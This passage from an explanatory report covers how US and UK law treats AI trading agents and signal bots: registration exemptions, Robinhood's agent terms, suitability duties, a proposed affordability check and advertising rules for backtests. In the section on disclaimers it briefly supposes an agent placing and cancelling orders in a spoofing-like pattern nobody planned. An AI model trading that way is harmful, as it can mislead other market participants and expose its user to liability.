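A commodity trading advisor is a person paid to advise others on futures, swaps and similar contracts. The CFTC treats event contracts as swaps, so a company that charges for messages such as "buy yes at 40 cents" generally fits the definition, even if software writes them. It must register unless an exemption applies.

The most useful exemption for bot sellers is CFTC Rule 4.14(a)(9), which covers standardised advice. To qualify, a seller must not tailor its advice to a particular client's positions or circumstances. It also must not "direct" clients' accounts, meaning it must not have authority to trade for a client without the client's specific authorisation.

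A company that sends the same signal to 2,000 subscribers, who each decide whether to trade, is probably exempt. If it lets subscribers connect an API key so that its bot places the orders, it is probably directing their accounts. It could argue that customers authorised every trade when they switched the bot on. That argument is stronger for a fixed rule the customer has read than for a language model that will choose the contracts later.

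The company could also lose the exemption even if it only sends messages, for example by asking about each customer's savings and adjusting the number of contracts to match. A seller therefore has a legal reason not to find out whether its signals suit its customers.

A separate exemption covers advisers who have had no more than 15 clients in the past 12 months and do not present themselves to the public as commodity trading advisors. Sellers can use the exemption for standardised advice without filing anything, so an unregistered seller is not necessarily breaking the law, but it should be able to name the exemption it relies on. The ban on fraud by commodity trading advisors applies whether or not they are registered.

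For stocks and other securities, the equivalent is an investment adviser, a person in the business of advising others on securities for pay. Smaller advisers usually register with a state and larger ones with the SEC. The Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation. The Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had kept publishing investment newsletters after the SEC revoked his registration because of criminal convictions. The Court held that he could do so without registering because his newsletters gave every subscriber the same advice, contained genuine commentary and were not timed to particular market events.

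The seller of a bot that sends everyone the same stock picks each Monday has a good claim to the exclusion. The claim is weaker if the bot sends an alert whenever a price jumps, because its messages are timed to market events, and weaker still if the seller already owns what the bot recommends. A language model that reads a user's portfolio and suggests changes gives personal advice, which the exclusion does not cover.

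Sellers also have a free-speech argument, but it applies poorly to automated trading. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court considered software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller had marketed it as a system to follow automatically, without using any judgement. The court held that commands sold on those terms did not have the usual constitutional protection for speech. A seller that advertises its software this way therefore weakens its claim to be a publisher.

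A broker is a person in the business of carrying out securities trades for others. A company is more likely to count as a broker if it takes a percentage of each trade, handles customers' money or recruits investors. For futures and event contracts, a firm that accepts orders but not money is an introducing broker, and one that also holds the money is a futures commission merchant. Both generally have to register with the CFTC. A bot seller that replaces its $49 subscription with a share of the broker's commission may therefore need a different licence, even though its software has not changed.

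### The gap for unleveraged crypto

A person who sells signals for buying bitcoin outright may not need a federal licence. Bitcoin is a commodity, but the definition of a commodity trading advisor covers advice on futures, swaps and certain leveraged trades, not outright purchases. The CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation in the ordinary crypto market after they happen, but it does not license the exchanges or advisers there. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive selling, and states license many crypto exchanges as money transmitters. Some other tokens are securities, so SEC rules apply to them.

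If a retail user buys crypto with borrowed money or margin, federal law generally treats the trade like a futures contract, which has to take place on a registered exchange. The main exception is for sellers that actually deliver the coins within 28 days.

Congress has been considering a broader system under the CLARITY bill, which the House has passed. The bill would require exchanges, brokers and dealers in "digital commodities" to register, according to Paul Hastings' *Derivatives Download*. CFTC chairman Michael Selig did not want to wait for it, and in August he told staff to explore what the agency could do under its existing powers, according to Orrick's *CFTC chairman directs staff to explore crypto asset market structure rules* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that by October 20, Congress had failed to pass a law before the midterm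 elections and Selig was going ahead without one.

The CFTC's existing powers over retail crypto are strongest where there is leverage, so its plan can do most there. A customer whose agent trades with tenfold leverage could gain new protections, while one whose agent just buys and sells coins might gain very little. Without leverage, a bad bot would take longer to lose a customer's money, but it could still lose all of it.

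### Event contracts and the states

The CFTC and several states disagree about whether event contracts, especially those on sports, are also gambling. Selig told Congress in April that these contracts belong under federal derivatives law, not state gambling law, according to PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026). The states argue that a contract on who wins a football game is a bet, so the exchange needs a state licence and must follow the state's age limits and other protections. In two early rulings in 2025, a federal judge in New Jersey sided with Kalshi and another in Maryland sided with the state.

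This dispute can affect customers who are not party to it. If an exchange has to leave a state, the agent may lose access to its markets while it still holds positions there. The seller should say which states it serves, how it checks where a customer lives, and what would happen to open contracts. Describing a product as "CFTC regulated" is not a substitute for this information, because it covers only the federal side of the dispute.

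### How UK law differs

UK law bans anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the UK as a business without authorisation or an exemption, and breaking the ban is a crime. Regulated activities include advising on investments, arranging deals in them and managing them.

In the UK, advising means giving an investor a view on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. If the company is unauthorised, its advice does not have to be personal to be regulated. A message telling 2,000 subscribers to buy a named share can therefore be regulated advice, even if *Lowe* would protect it in the United States. The UK also excludes newspapers and similar publications, unless their main purpose is to give investment advice or lead readers to trade. Most signal services would not qualify for this exclusion.

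Arranging means helping to bring about someone else's purchase or sale, for example by passing an order to a broker. Companies that merely provide a means of communication are excluded, and an AI company whose model sends orders through an MCP link might try to rely on this. The exclusion fits a telephone network better than an AI company whose model also chose the order.

Managing investments means using discretion over investments that belong to someone else. The FCA already treats copy trading as managing investments when the trades go through without any action by the customer. An agent that chooses and places its own trades looks similar, so its seller would need a good reason to claim that it isn't managing investments.

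In the UK, some event contracts are regulated as financial products and others as gambling. In April 2019 the FCA permanently banned firms from selling binary options to retail customers. The term covers event contracts on financial outcomes such as share prices and interest rates, including the earlier example of a March rate cut. A contract on an election or a football match is generally a bet, and an exchange offering it in Great Britain needs a licence from the Gambling Commission. An agent with access to an American exchange could switch between the two kinds within seconds, so a product for UK users would have to block some markets.

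The FCA has also banned the sale of crypto derivatives, including perpetual futures, to retail customers since January 2021. Unleveraged crypto is legal to sell, and a full licensing system is due to start on October 25, 2027 under regulations made in early 2026. Firms can apply for authorisation between September 30, 2026 and February 28, 2027. Those that do can generally keep operating while the FCA decides, but a late applicant may have to stop taking new business when the system starts.

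The new regulated activities include running a crypto trading platform, dealing, arranging deals and safeguarding customers' coins. They do not include giving advice on ordinary crypto or managing a portfolio of it. A firm whose bot places orders may therefore need authorisation as an arranger or dealer, while a firm that only sends crypto signals may not. UK rules on financial promotions already apply to both, even when the seller is abroad.

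### Three products compared

The next table applies the six questions to a $49-a-month bot that sends signals for Kalshi event contracts, an outside agent linked to Robinhood, and Robinhood's own in-app agent.

| Question | $49 signal bot | Outside agent linked to a broker | Platform's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it trade? | Event contracts | Stocks, options and crypto | Stocks, options and crypto |
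| Who decides on each trade? | The customer, after reading the signal | The model, unless the user approves each trade | The model, if the user turns off approvals |
| Does the output depend on the customer? | No | Yes, the model can read the user's accounts | Yes, and the agent also remembers past sessions |
| Who earns money? | The seller, from a flat fee | The AI company, from subscriptions or usage; the broker, from trades | The broker, from trades; the AI company, from usage |
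| Who holds the money? | The exchange | The broker | The broker |
| Likely US position | Commodity trading advisor, exempt from registration | Registered broker; unclear whether the AI company is an adviser | Registered broker; unclear whether the agent gives advice |
| Main UK issue | Interest-rate contracts banned for retail users; sports and election contracts are bets | The AI company may be advising, arranging or managing | The platform may be managing investments |

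The signal bot is the easiest to classify, but its seller can also change its classification by accident more easily than with the other products. The exemption depends on the customer making each decision and on every customer getting the same message. An "auto-trade" button breaks the first condition, and a "personalise my signals" button breaks the second. Adding stock picks would also bring in the Investment Advisers Act. A reviewer should repeat the six questions whenever the seller adds a feature.

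Whether a linked agent gives advice may depend on what the user types. The earlier ROAR instruction is a fixed rule that leaves the model nothing to decide, so it is hard to call the result advice. But the request for a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers requires the model to make almost every decision. A person who chose that portfolio for a fee after reading the customer's account history would almost certainly be an investment adviser.

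When investment advice comes from a model, it is unclear who the adviser would be. Husch Blackwell lawyers writing on LexBlog say it could be the developer of the agent, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users. They expect the SEC to settle the question case by case through enforcement, possibly with years of litigation. The AI company can argue that it sells a general assistant and that few subscribers use it to pick stocks. That argument is weaker if the company advertises the assistant for trading or builds trading features. A small developer that sells a ready-made "trading strategist" to run on someone else's model would also find the argument harder to make.

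The platform's own agent involves fewer companies. The broker chooses which models to offer, builds the tools and earns money from the trades, so it can't easily claim that the customer brought the agent. It can still argue that the customer supplies the strategy and the agent only carries it out. This argument is convincing for the ROAR instruction but much less so for the AI suppliers.

### Robinhood's position

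Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents. Customers assume all risk for the orders their agents place and for what an AI company does with their data. Robinhood also tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs, even when they have told the agent to trade without asking them first.

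There is a reasonable case for this position. The customer chose the agent, wrote the instructions and decided how much money to put in. The model runs on another company's computers, where the broker can't inspect it. Customers have long connected their own software to brokers, and few people would expect a broker to compensate a customer for a mistake in the customer's own spreadsheet.

However, most people who link a chatbot did not build it and can't inspect it. Robinhood designed the connection, publishes instructions for linking particular AI products, and gets more trades as a result. It also keeps records that could show where a mistake happened. Finder notes that Robinhood's support team can compare what a customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did, to help resolve disputes.

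The terms for Robinhood's own agent go further. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, in a version for employees testing the product before its release, calls the agent "a first-party experience powered by a third-party large language model". It then states that the agent's output comes from the outside model and not from Robinhood, that the agent is not an investment adviser, and that the user is responsible for the strategy and the trades. Customers' terms may differ from the test version, but a reviewer can look for the same clauses in them:

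- The agent can run scheduled tasks as often as every minute, and the user is responsible for monitoring them.
- Pausing the agent does not cancel orders it has already sent.
- A user who turns off approvals may not see quotes or disclosures before a trade, even those the law requires, and agrees not to make a claim over this.
- Robinhood is not liable for investment losses, as far as the law allows.
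- Disputes go to arbitration under the main customer agreement.
- Users cannot make a formal complaint by typing it to the agent, which does not record or pass on complaints.

A customer who has done everything else by chat could easily overlook the last clause. After a loss, the customer should complain through the broker's official channel and keep a copy of the complaint.

Under Robinhood's terms for an earlier product, a chat assistant can fill in an order ticket, but Robinhood executes nothing until the customer has reviewed the details and pressed the final button. It is accurate to tell that customer "the decision was yours". Saying the same to a customer whose agent traded with approvals off only assigns them the loss, because they never reviewed the trade.

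### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

A contract cannot remove duties that come from statute. The Securities Exchange Act voids any term that waives compliance with it, and the Investment Advisers Act has a similar provision. A broker still has to supervise its business, keep records and seek good prices for its customers, whether a person or an AI agent writes the orders. A disclaimer that the agent "is not an investment adviser" has no effect if the agent meets the legal definition of one.

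But disclaimers can affect whether a duty arises. An American broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation. If the broker truly recommends nothing and the customer makes the decisions, that duty may not apply. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether what happened matches the contract.

When a trade goes wrong, responsibility depends more on the cause than on how the product is labelled. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy $100 of a stock and the account ends up with $1,000 of it. If the log shows that the model sent an order for $100, the broker made the error and should correct it. If the model sent an order for $1,000, the user bears the loss under Robinhood's terms. The user might then bring a claim against the AI company, but is unlikely to recover much. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped its liability at the greater of $100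 or the amount the customer paid in the previous year. If a bot seller lied about what its product would do, the user may have a fraud claim against the seller regardless of the contract.

Some trades are illegal because of what the trader intended. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it, which can mislead other traders about demand. An agent might place and cancel orders in the same pattern without anyone having planned it. Robinhood's employee terms make the user responsible for such activity whether or not the user intended it. Those terms can settle whether Robinhood or the user pays, but they cannot replace the intent that the offence requires.

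According to LexBlog, the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for what their trading algorithms do, but it is unclear how those cases apply to a system that generates orders by its own logic. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing rules cover AI, but did not address intent. Until a court or regulator does so, a user who sees an agent repeatedly placing and cancelling orders should switch it off, because continuing after noticing the pattern would make it harder to claim ignorance.

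### The House letter and the SEC

On June 23, 2026, seven House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about agents linked to brokerage accounts. (Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) gives the number as eight, but the letter has seven signatories.) They argued that disclaimers like Robinhood's create uncertainty about who is legally responsible, and asked 13 questions. The main ones were:

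- Did the SEC approve any of these products, or give the brokers guidance, before they launched?
- Does a customer's use of a third-party agent reduce any of the broker's duties?
- When does an agent or its developer have to register as a broker or adviser?
- Do the people who provide or control an agent have to act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest?
- What liability do AI developers have when their agents trade for retail users?
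- Has the SEC required or recommended controls such as funding limits, order-size limits and trade logs?
- Can the SEC deal with the risks under existing law, or does Congress need to act?

The lawmakers also asked the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal, which it had withdrawn in June 2025, on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology. The proposal focused on technology that firms use to influence investors, so reviving it unchanged might not settle who is responsible for an agent that the customer supplies.

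The letter set a deadline of July 31. In a personal blog post, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, elmerdata (2026) reported finding no public reply as of August 13. The lack of a public reply is weak evidence of the SEC's views, because the signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel an answer, and agencies sometimes reply to such letters privately or not at all.

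Atkins had already said in a May speech that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. This general principle seems to cover a broker that builds an agent into its own app, and it is hard to reconcile with terms that attribute the agent's output to someone else. As elmerdata points out, it does not settle who is responsible for a linked agent, where the broker supplies the account, an AI company supplies the model and the customer connects the two. Each could say that another deployed the tool. Atkins's July statement on the SEC's regulatory agenda announced no rule on the subject.

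FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has gone a little further. In its 2026 oversight report, it identified agents that act without human validation as an emerging risk for brokers to manage, according to Finder. It had told brokers in 2024 that its existing rules apply when they use generative AI, including tools from other companies. A broker would find it hard to avoid those rules for its own in-app agent, but it can still argue that a linked agent is the customer's tool and not one the broker uses.

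### The CFTC forum and the UK review

The CFTC took up similar questions on October 28, 2026, at the first of a series of public forums it had announced in September (CFTC, 2026). One of the forum's two sessions covered agents that carry out transactions for market participants and which CFTC requirements might apply to them. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) lists speakers from trading and technology companies and a trade association for investment funds, but none from a consumer group.

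Selig promised a "grounded" approach that takes account of the risks, and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. His example was a refrigerator that earns rewards on its owner's crypto and spends them on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he used this example to ask whether the developer should register, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. He said current rules assume that regulators can identify each participant and its role in a trade.

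Selig saw benefits too, such as giving small traders risk-management tools that only institutions have had. He also warned that agents could behave unexpectedly as markets shift, and that agents built on similar models might all trade the same way. The House Democrats raised much the same concerns, but Selig runs an agency that can write rules. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that he indicated the agency may do so for AI used in trading and financial advice. In April he was its only commissioner, and lawmakers asked whether it had enough staff for its growing responsibilities.

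In January 2026, the UK's FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services. The Mills Review covers agents that act for consumers, and whether rules written for firms and human advisers will still work when software makes more of the decisions. Mills was due to make recommendations to the FCA's board in the summer. The FCA can change its own rules and guidance in response, but the Treasury and Parliament decide which activities need authorisation. Requiring authorisation for advice on ordinary crypto, for example, would take new legislation.

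## Matching the agent to the customer

A company can hold every licence it needs and still have no duty to check whether a customer can afford to use its trading agent. The usual duty of this kind is suitability, which requires a firm to check that a recommendation or managed strategy fits the customer's finances, aims and tolerance for loss. It applies to firms that give advice or manage money, but mostly not to firms that only carry out customers' orders. This is one reason it matters that Robinhood calls its agent accounts self-directed.

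### What American brokers and advisers must check

The SEC's main rule for brokers who deal with retail customers is Regulation Best Interest. It applies only when a broker recommends a securities trade, strategy or account, and the broker must then "act in the best interest of the retail customer". eCFR's *Regulation best interest* requires the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation could suit at least some customers and that it suits this particular customer. A broker that recommends a series of trades also needs reason to believe that the series as a whole is not excessive. This test fits trading agents well, because an agent can make many small trades that each look harmless but together do a lot of damage.

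The broker judges all this against a profile of the customer's finances, experience, need for ready cash and risk tolerance, plus "any other information the retail customer may disclose" to the broker. If a customer tells a broker's own agent that they once lost their savings on sports betting, that disclosure arguably becomes part of the profile. A broker whose agent does not pass on complaints, as in Robinhood's employee terms, could easily miss it.

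Warning customers about an agent does not replace checking that it suits them. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 23-20* quotes SEC staff as saying that disclosing a conflict of interest does not by itself satisfy the duty to act in the customer's best interest. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* adds that firms must understand a strategy's risks, rewards and costs before recommending it. That is difficult when an agent run by a language model may change its strategy from one week to the next.

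Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client first. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC said an adviser must "at all times, serve the best interest of its client". Regulation Best Interest applies when a recommendation is made, but an adviser who manages an account continuously must also monitor it. In 2017, SEC staff told robo-advisers, which manage portfolios by algorithm, that they owe the same fiduciary duty and that their questionnaires must collect enough information to support the advice.

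Neither duty helps much with an agent that trades only event contracts or bitcoin, because these are generally not securities.

### How the futures rule differs

The National Futures Association (NFA) is the industry body that oversees futures brokers and commodity trading advisors. Its Rule 2-30 requires members to ask retail customers about their income, net worth, age and trading experience, and to explain the risks in light of the answers. For some customers, the only adequate explanation is that futures are too risky for them. They can still decide to trade, but the firm may not make individual recommendations to them.

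The NFA argued in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; National Futures Association; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2010) that all futures are volatile, so it makes little sense to call one trade appropriate for a customer and another inappropriate. In its view, the time to judge is when the customer decides to trade futures at all. NFA committees thought the differences between this approach and suitability in the securities industry were "largely semantic".

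Rule 2-30 requires a check at the start, but it does not require anyone to ask whether a trading agent's 500th trade of the month still suits the customer. Brokers must ask active customers for updated information at least once a year, but an agent could empty the account long before the first update. If a customer doesn't respond, the rule treats the old answers as confirmed.

A CFTC rule (eCFR) also requires futures brokers to obtain a customer's signed acknowledgement of a standard risk statement. The statement, reprinted in FIA's customer booklet (2021), tells customers to consider whether trading is "suitable for you", which leaves that judgement to them. Crypto customers used to get a further NFA disclosure, but the association repealed that requirement in October 2025, according to Sidley's *National Futures Association Repeals Virtual Currency and Virtual Currency Derivative* (2025).

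### The three British tests

A UK firm that gives personal investment advice or manages a customer's portfolio must take reasonable steps to ensure that "a personal recommendation, or a decision to trade, is suitable". It must ask about the customer's knowledge, aims and ability to bear losses, and it must not go ahead without enough information. Using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility. Because the rule covers decisions to trade, it applies to an agent that manages a portfolio even if the agent never recommends anything.

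Appropriateness is a narrower check for customers who buy complex products without advice. The firm asks whether the customer has "the necessary experience and knowledge" to understand the risks. If not, it must warn them but can usually let them continue. The rules for crypto are stricter, and since October 2023 a new customer responding to a promotion has generally had to pass the test before buying. Many customers also sign a statement that they will not put more than 10% of their net assets into high-risk investments, though firms rely largely on the figures customers give them.

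The Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires authorised firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, design each product for a defined group of customers, and monitor how different groups fare. FCA guidance lists poor health, difficult life events, low savings and weak financial skills as sources of vulnerability. The Duty does not require a suitability check on each customer, but a broker would have to respond if its records showed that agents lost the most money for customers with the smallest accounts.

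### Where nobody makes the check

The first gap is the self-directed American account, where the broker says it recommends nothing. Options are a partial exception. Before a customer can trade them, the broker must collect information about the customer's finances and goals, then approve the account, even if the customer will make every decision. Regulators could require similar approval for agents.

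A second gap opens when retail users join an event-contract exchange directly. Every trade goes through a clearing house, which collects money from both sides and pays the winner. Customers traditionally reached the clearing house through a broker, but some clearing houses now admit them as members. The National Futures Association (2026) told the CFTC in a February letter that it does not oversee clearing houses, so its customer rules, including 2-30, do not protect these users. The NFA has a reason to complain because its members compete with the direct exchanges, but CFTC staff had also described a "gap" in the duties that brokers usually perform, and Caroline Pham, then the agency's acting chairman, spoke of an "exponential increase" in direct retail clearing, as Mondo Visione reported.

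Two people can therefore buy the same contract with different protection. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) describes Robinhood as a futures commission merchant, so its customers come under Rule 2-30, while direct members of an exchange do not.

The CFTC proposed a partial remedy on December 3, 2026. According to Cryptured's *CFTC proposes rules for direct retail derivatives clearing* (2026), retail members would have to trade through a designated broker, which would sign them up and give them a risk disclosure before their first position. If that broker is an NFA member, Rule 2-30 would presumably apply. Members would have to fully fund their positions, so they could not lose more than they deposited. CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026) reports that the proposal is not in force and may change after a 60-day comment period.

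The third gap is software from unlicensed sellers. An exempt signal seller is unlikely to ask about customers' finances, and an AI company selling a general assistant may not know that a subscriber uses it to trade. Someone who connects such an assistant to a directly held exchange account could start trading without any company asking about their savings.

### Whether an agent's trade is a recommendation

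Much of the American protection depends on whether a message counts as a "recommendation", a term Regulation Best Interest does not define. Under FINRA guidance from 2001, the test is whether a customer would reasonably see the message as a call to act. The more closely the message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

A broker can argue that an agent's trade is not a recommendation. If the customer has turned approvals off, the software carries out an instruction without first sending the customer a message to act on. Under FINRA's guidance, a list of stocks that a search tool produces from a customer's own criteria is not normally a recommendation. The earlier instruction to buy ROAR after each 2% fall is more specific than such a search.

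The opposite argument, that the agent's trades are recommendations, is stronger when the agent picks the investments. If the customer must approve each trade, a prompt to buy a particular stock, chosen after the model has read the customer's account, looks like a call to act. If the agent trades without approval, a useful precedent is *Rafael Pinchas* (1999), in which the SEC treated trades that a human broker's client had not specifically authorised as implicitly recommended. It would be odd if a broker could avoid its duty by building software that trades without asking. The broker could reply that the customer did authorise the agent, but full discretion over an account brings the broker closer to being an investment adviser, with a heavier duty.

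When a broker's own agent selects stocks, its selections seem best treated as recommendations under Regulation Best Interest. Treating an outside agent's selections the same way helps customers less, because the rule binds only brokers and their staff, and the AI company is usually neither. A broker could still make its own recommendation by urging a particular customer to open an agent account, since the rule covers recommendations about accounts.

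### The SEC proposal that would have avoided the question

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a conflict-of-interest rule, which House Democrats have asked it to revisit. The rule would have covered brokers and advisers that used predictive technology in almost any interaction with investors, including app notifications, whether or not the firm had made a recommendation. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, rather than just disclose it.

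Suppose a broker earns money on every trade and its in-app agent tends to choose strategies that trade often. The proposal would have required the broker to test for this tendency and remove it if it favoured the firm over the customer. It would not have required the broker to check whether the customer could afford the losses, so it would have complemented a suitability check without replacing one.

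Critics mainly objected to the proposal's breadth. The definition covered any model or similar process that predicts or guides investment behaviour, which critics said could include a spreadsheet or a retirement calculator. Firms also argued that existing duties already covered conflicts, and that the cost of testing would lead them to withdraw useful tools. Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal, saying it abandoned the SEC's usual reliance on disclosure.

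The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others, and said any future attempt would start with a new proposal. Critics fairly called the original too broad. A version limited to software that selects or places trades would avoid most of that criticism and would cover the products that brokers began selling a year later.

### One customer under each set of rules

*Prediction markets have made betting easier than ever* (Garcia, 2026) describes two young Kalshi users who lost heavily while trading by hand. A 21-year-old with about $20,000 in savings lost roughly half of it in five months. After losing on the 2024 election, he tried to recover the money with contracts on the weather and on bitcoin's price at the end of the hour. The other joined two days after turning 18, around the time a psychiatrist diagnosed him with a gambling addiction, and lost more than $2,000 in six months.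 He had moved all his savings to Kalshi because it paid interest on balances, and he said this encouraged him to keep betting.

The two cases show which customers a check should identify, although neither involved an agent and two cases cannot show how common such losses are. An agent could make it easier to chase losses by trading through the night, but one with a fixed limit might stop a user from chasing them. Kalshi told Garcia that it offers self-exclusion and lets users set limits. Both controls depend on users recognising the problem, and a reviewer should test whether the controls also stop a connected agent.

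Suppose a customer with $3,000 in savings and past gambling losses wants an agent to trade contracts on bitcoin's hourly price. Every hour the agent buys 40 contracts at 50 cents each, for $20. At Kalshi's standard rate, the fees are 70 cents a trade, or $504 over 30 days. An agent with no forecasting skill would lose about a sixth of the customer's savings each month in fees alone.

| Rule | What it would require if it applied | What it would miss |
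|---|---|---|
| Regulation Best Interest | A reasonable basis for the whole series of trades, which the fees would make hard to show | Event contracts; trades nobody recommended |
| US adviser's fiduciary duty | Advice in the customer's best interest, and monitoring; the adviser should refuse this strategy | Sellers that advise only on event contracts |
| NFA Rule 2-30 | Questions about income, net worth, age and experience, then probably a warning that trading is too risky | Gambling losses, unless the firm asks; customers who ignore the warning; direct exchange members |
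| UK suitability | A check on the ability to bear losses, which this customer should fail | Unauthorised sellers |
| UK appropriateness | A test of knowledge and experience | Low savings and gambling losses |
| UK Consumer Duty | A product designed to avoid foreseeable harm, and support for vulnerable customers | Problems the customer hides; firms the FCA does not authorise |

Of the American tests, the one for excessive trading suits this agent best, but it does not cover what the agent trades. The tests of experience could even pass customers they should screen out, because someone who has lost money on hundreds of similar contracts may answer every question about them correctly.

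The UK bans the sale of these bitcoin contracts to retail customers. Its gambling rules, which would cover football contracts, deal with this customer more directly than its financial rules do. Online gambling companies in Great Britain must take part in a national self-exclusion scheme. They generally must also check for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, once a customer's net deposits pass £150 in 30 days. An American exchange that wants its contracts regulated as finance could still adopt both measures.

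### The case for and against checking customers

The reason to check whether a customer can afford to use an agent is how quickly it can act. A person who trades by hand has to return to the app for each purchase and may notice the falling balance, but an agent can make 24 purchases a day while the customer is at work or asleep. A check before the agent starts may therefore be the last time anyone considers whether the customer can afford the trading. The people most at risk may also be the least likely to set their own limit.

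One objection is that checks would shut out people with little money. Robinhood's agent accounts are small on average, and a full review by a human adviser could cost more than such an account would ever earn the broker. Firms might respond by serving only wealthier customers. Those they reject could still trade by hand or use an offshore bot sold without checks.

Personal choice is another argument against screening customers. Adults can legally spend $100 on lottery tickets without a financial check. Requiring them to reveal their debts and gambling history before trying an agent would be intrusive, and some would lie to get access.

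Suitability checks also cannot fix a bad product. If an agent loses money for nearly everyone, matching it to richer customers only ensures that they can afford the losses. A firm should therefore test the agent's results and costs before matching it to customers.

These objections are convincing for small, capped accounts but much weaker for large ones. A reasonable compromise would let anyone try an agent with perhaps $100 in total after a short risk warning. Customers would go through the full check before they could add more, borrow or use leverage. The cap has to cover lifetime deposits, because a $100 limit on the balance would let a customer lose $100 every day.

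### A check that a firm could use

The check should take a few minutes, and each answer should change what the agent is allowed to do. The firm that holds the account is best placed to run the check, since it can see deposits and losses that the agent's seller may not.

| Question | What the firm does with the answer |
|---|---|
| How much could you lose without missing a bill or borrowing? | Sets this as the cap on total deposits |
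| How many months of expenses would your remaining savings cover? | Keeps the customer at the $100 trial limit if the answer is less than three |
| Is any of this money borrowed, or needed within a year? | Does not accept that money |
| In the past year, have you bet more than you could afford, or gone back to win back losses? | Blocks short-dated contracts and leverage, and offers self-exclusion |
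| What do you want the agent to achieve? | Declines if the customer needs income or hopes to recover earlier losses |

The gambling question adapts two items from the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard screening questionnaire. The three-month threshold is a judgement, and a firm could defend a different one. A customer who fails should not be able to retry immediately with different answers. The firm can keep the original answers and ask for an explanation after a day or more.

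Checking once a year that the agent still suits the customer is not enough for software that trades every hour. The firm should repeat the check before it raises a limit or lets the agent trade a new kind of product. It should also pause the agent and repeat the check when losses reach half the amount the customer said they could afford to lose, or when the customer makes several deposits soon after losing money.

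If the customer with $3,000 says they could afford to lose $150 and admits to chasing losses, the firm should refuse to let the agent trade hourly contracts. If the customer hid the gambling, the $150 cap would still apply. Fees alone, at $16.80 a day, would reach the cap in about nine days, and the agent would have to stop with most of the savings untouched.

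## Checking the advertising and the disclosures

Customers see a seller's ad before anyone asks about their savings, and an unlicensed seller may never ask. Some advertising rules apply to unlicensed sellers even where suitability rules do not, and anyone who has seen an ad can check it. A hypothetical ad might say, "Our AI wins 87% of trades, up 412% in backtests, from $49 a month." Whether this ad is lawful depends on what the agent trades, who sells it and where the customer lives.

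### Simulated results for futures and event contracts

CFTC Rule 4.41 covers advertising by operators of pooled futures funds and by commodity trading advisors, including companies that charge for signals on event contracts or run agents that trade them. It does not cover advice on buying bitcoin outright.

The regulation on eCFR bans deceptive advertising and sets conditions for testimonials and simulated results. An ad with a testimonial must prominently disclose that other clients may have had a different experience and that the testimonial is not a guarantee. If the seller paid more than a nominal sum for the testimonial, the ad must also disclose that.

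Simulated results must carry a warning with set wording, about 100 words long. The warning states that nobody made these trades, that the results may not properly account for thin markets, and that simulated trading programs have "the benefit of hindsight". A written warning must be prominent and right next to the results, so a link at the bottom of a website is not enough. The CFTC's *Advertising by Commodity Pool Operators, Commodity Trading Advisors, and the Principals Thereof* (2007) clarified where the warning must go and added the restrictions on testimonials.

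A CFTC staff letter confirmed that the rule applies even to advisors who are exempt from registration, so a signal seller that relies on the exemption for standardised advice must still print the warning. The part on simulated results begins "No person may present", so on its face it also covers an influencer who reposts an advisor's backtest chart.

The warning does little to ensure that the backtest is sound. A seller could test 100 strategies and print the warning beside the results of the best one. The general ban on deception might still apply, but someone would have to find out that the seller had tested the other 99.

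The National Futures Association's Rule 2-29 is stricter, but it binds only the association's members. According to CertFuel's *Communication with the Public and Promotional Material*, an exam-preparation page, members must give the risk of loss equal prominence whenever they mention profit, and they may not claim that futures trading suits everyone. Figures from real accounts must be representative of all reasonably comparable accounts over the same period, so a member cannot advertise only its best customer's results.

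The association requires its own longer warning for hypothetical results. Members must also disclose the main assumptions behind the simulation and show the real results of customer accounts they have directed. Once a trading programme has three months of real results, a member may no longer advertise hypothetical ones for it. This restriction would remove many backtests from ads for trading agents, but exempt signal sellers are usually not members, so they can keep using backtests.

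NFA membership does not guarantee honest advertising. Hedge Fund Law Report's *NFA Sanctions CPO and Principal for Performance Advertising Violations* describes a registered fund operator that presented hypothetical results as actual performance.

### Backtests and net returns for securities

The SEC's Marketing Rule applies to investment advisers registered, or required to be registered, with the SEC. An adviser must be able to substantiate any material fact in an ad if the SEC asks, and must give risks fair and balanced treatment alongside benefits. If the ad shows a return before fees, it must show the return after fees at least as prominently, for the same period and by the same method.

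An adviser may show hypothetical performance only if it meets three conditions:

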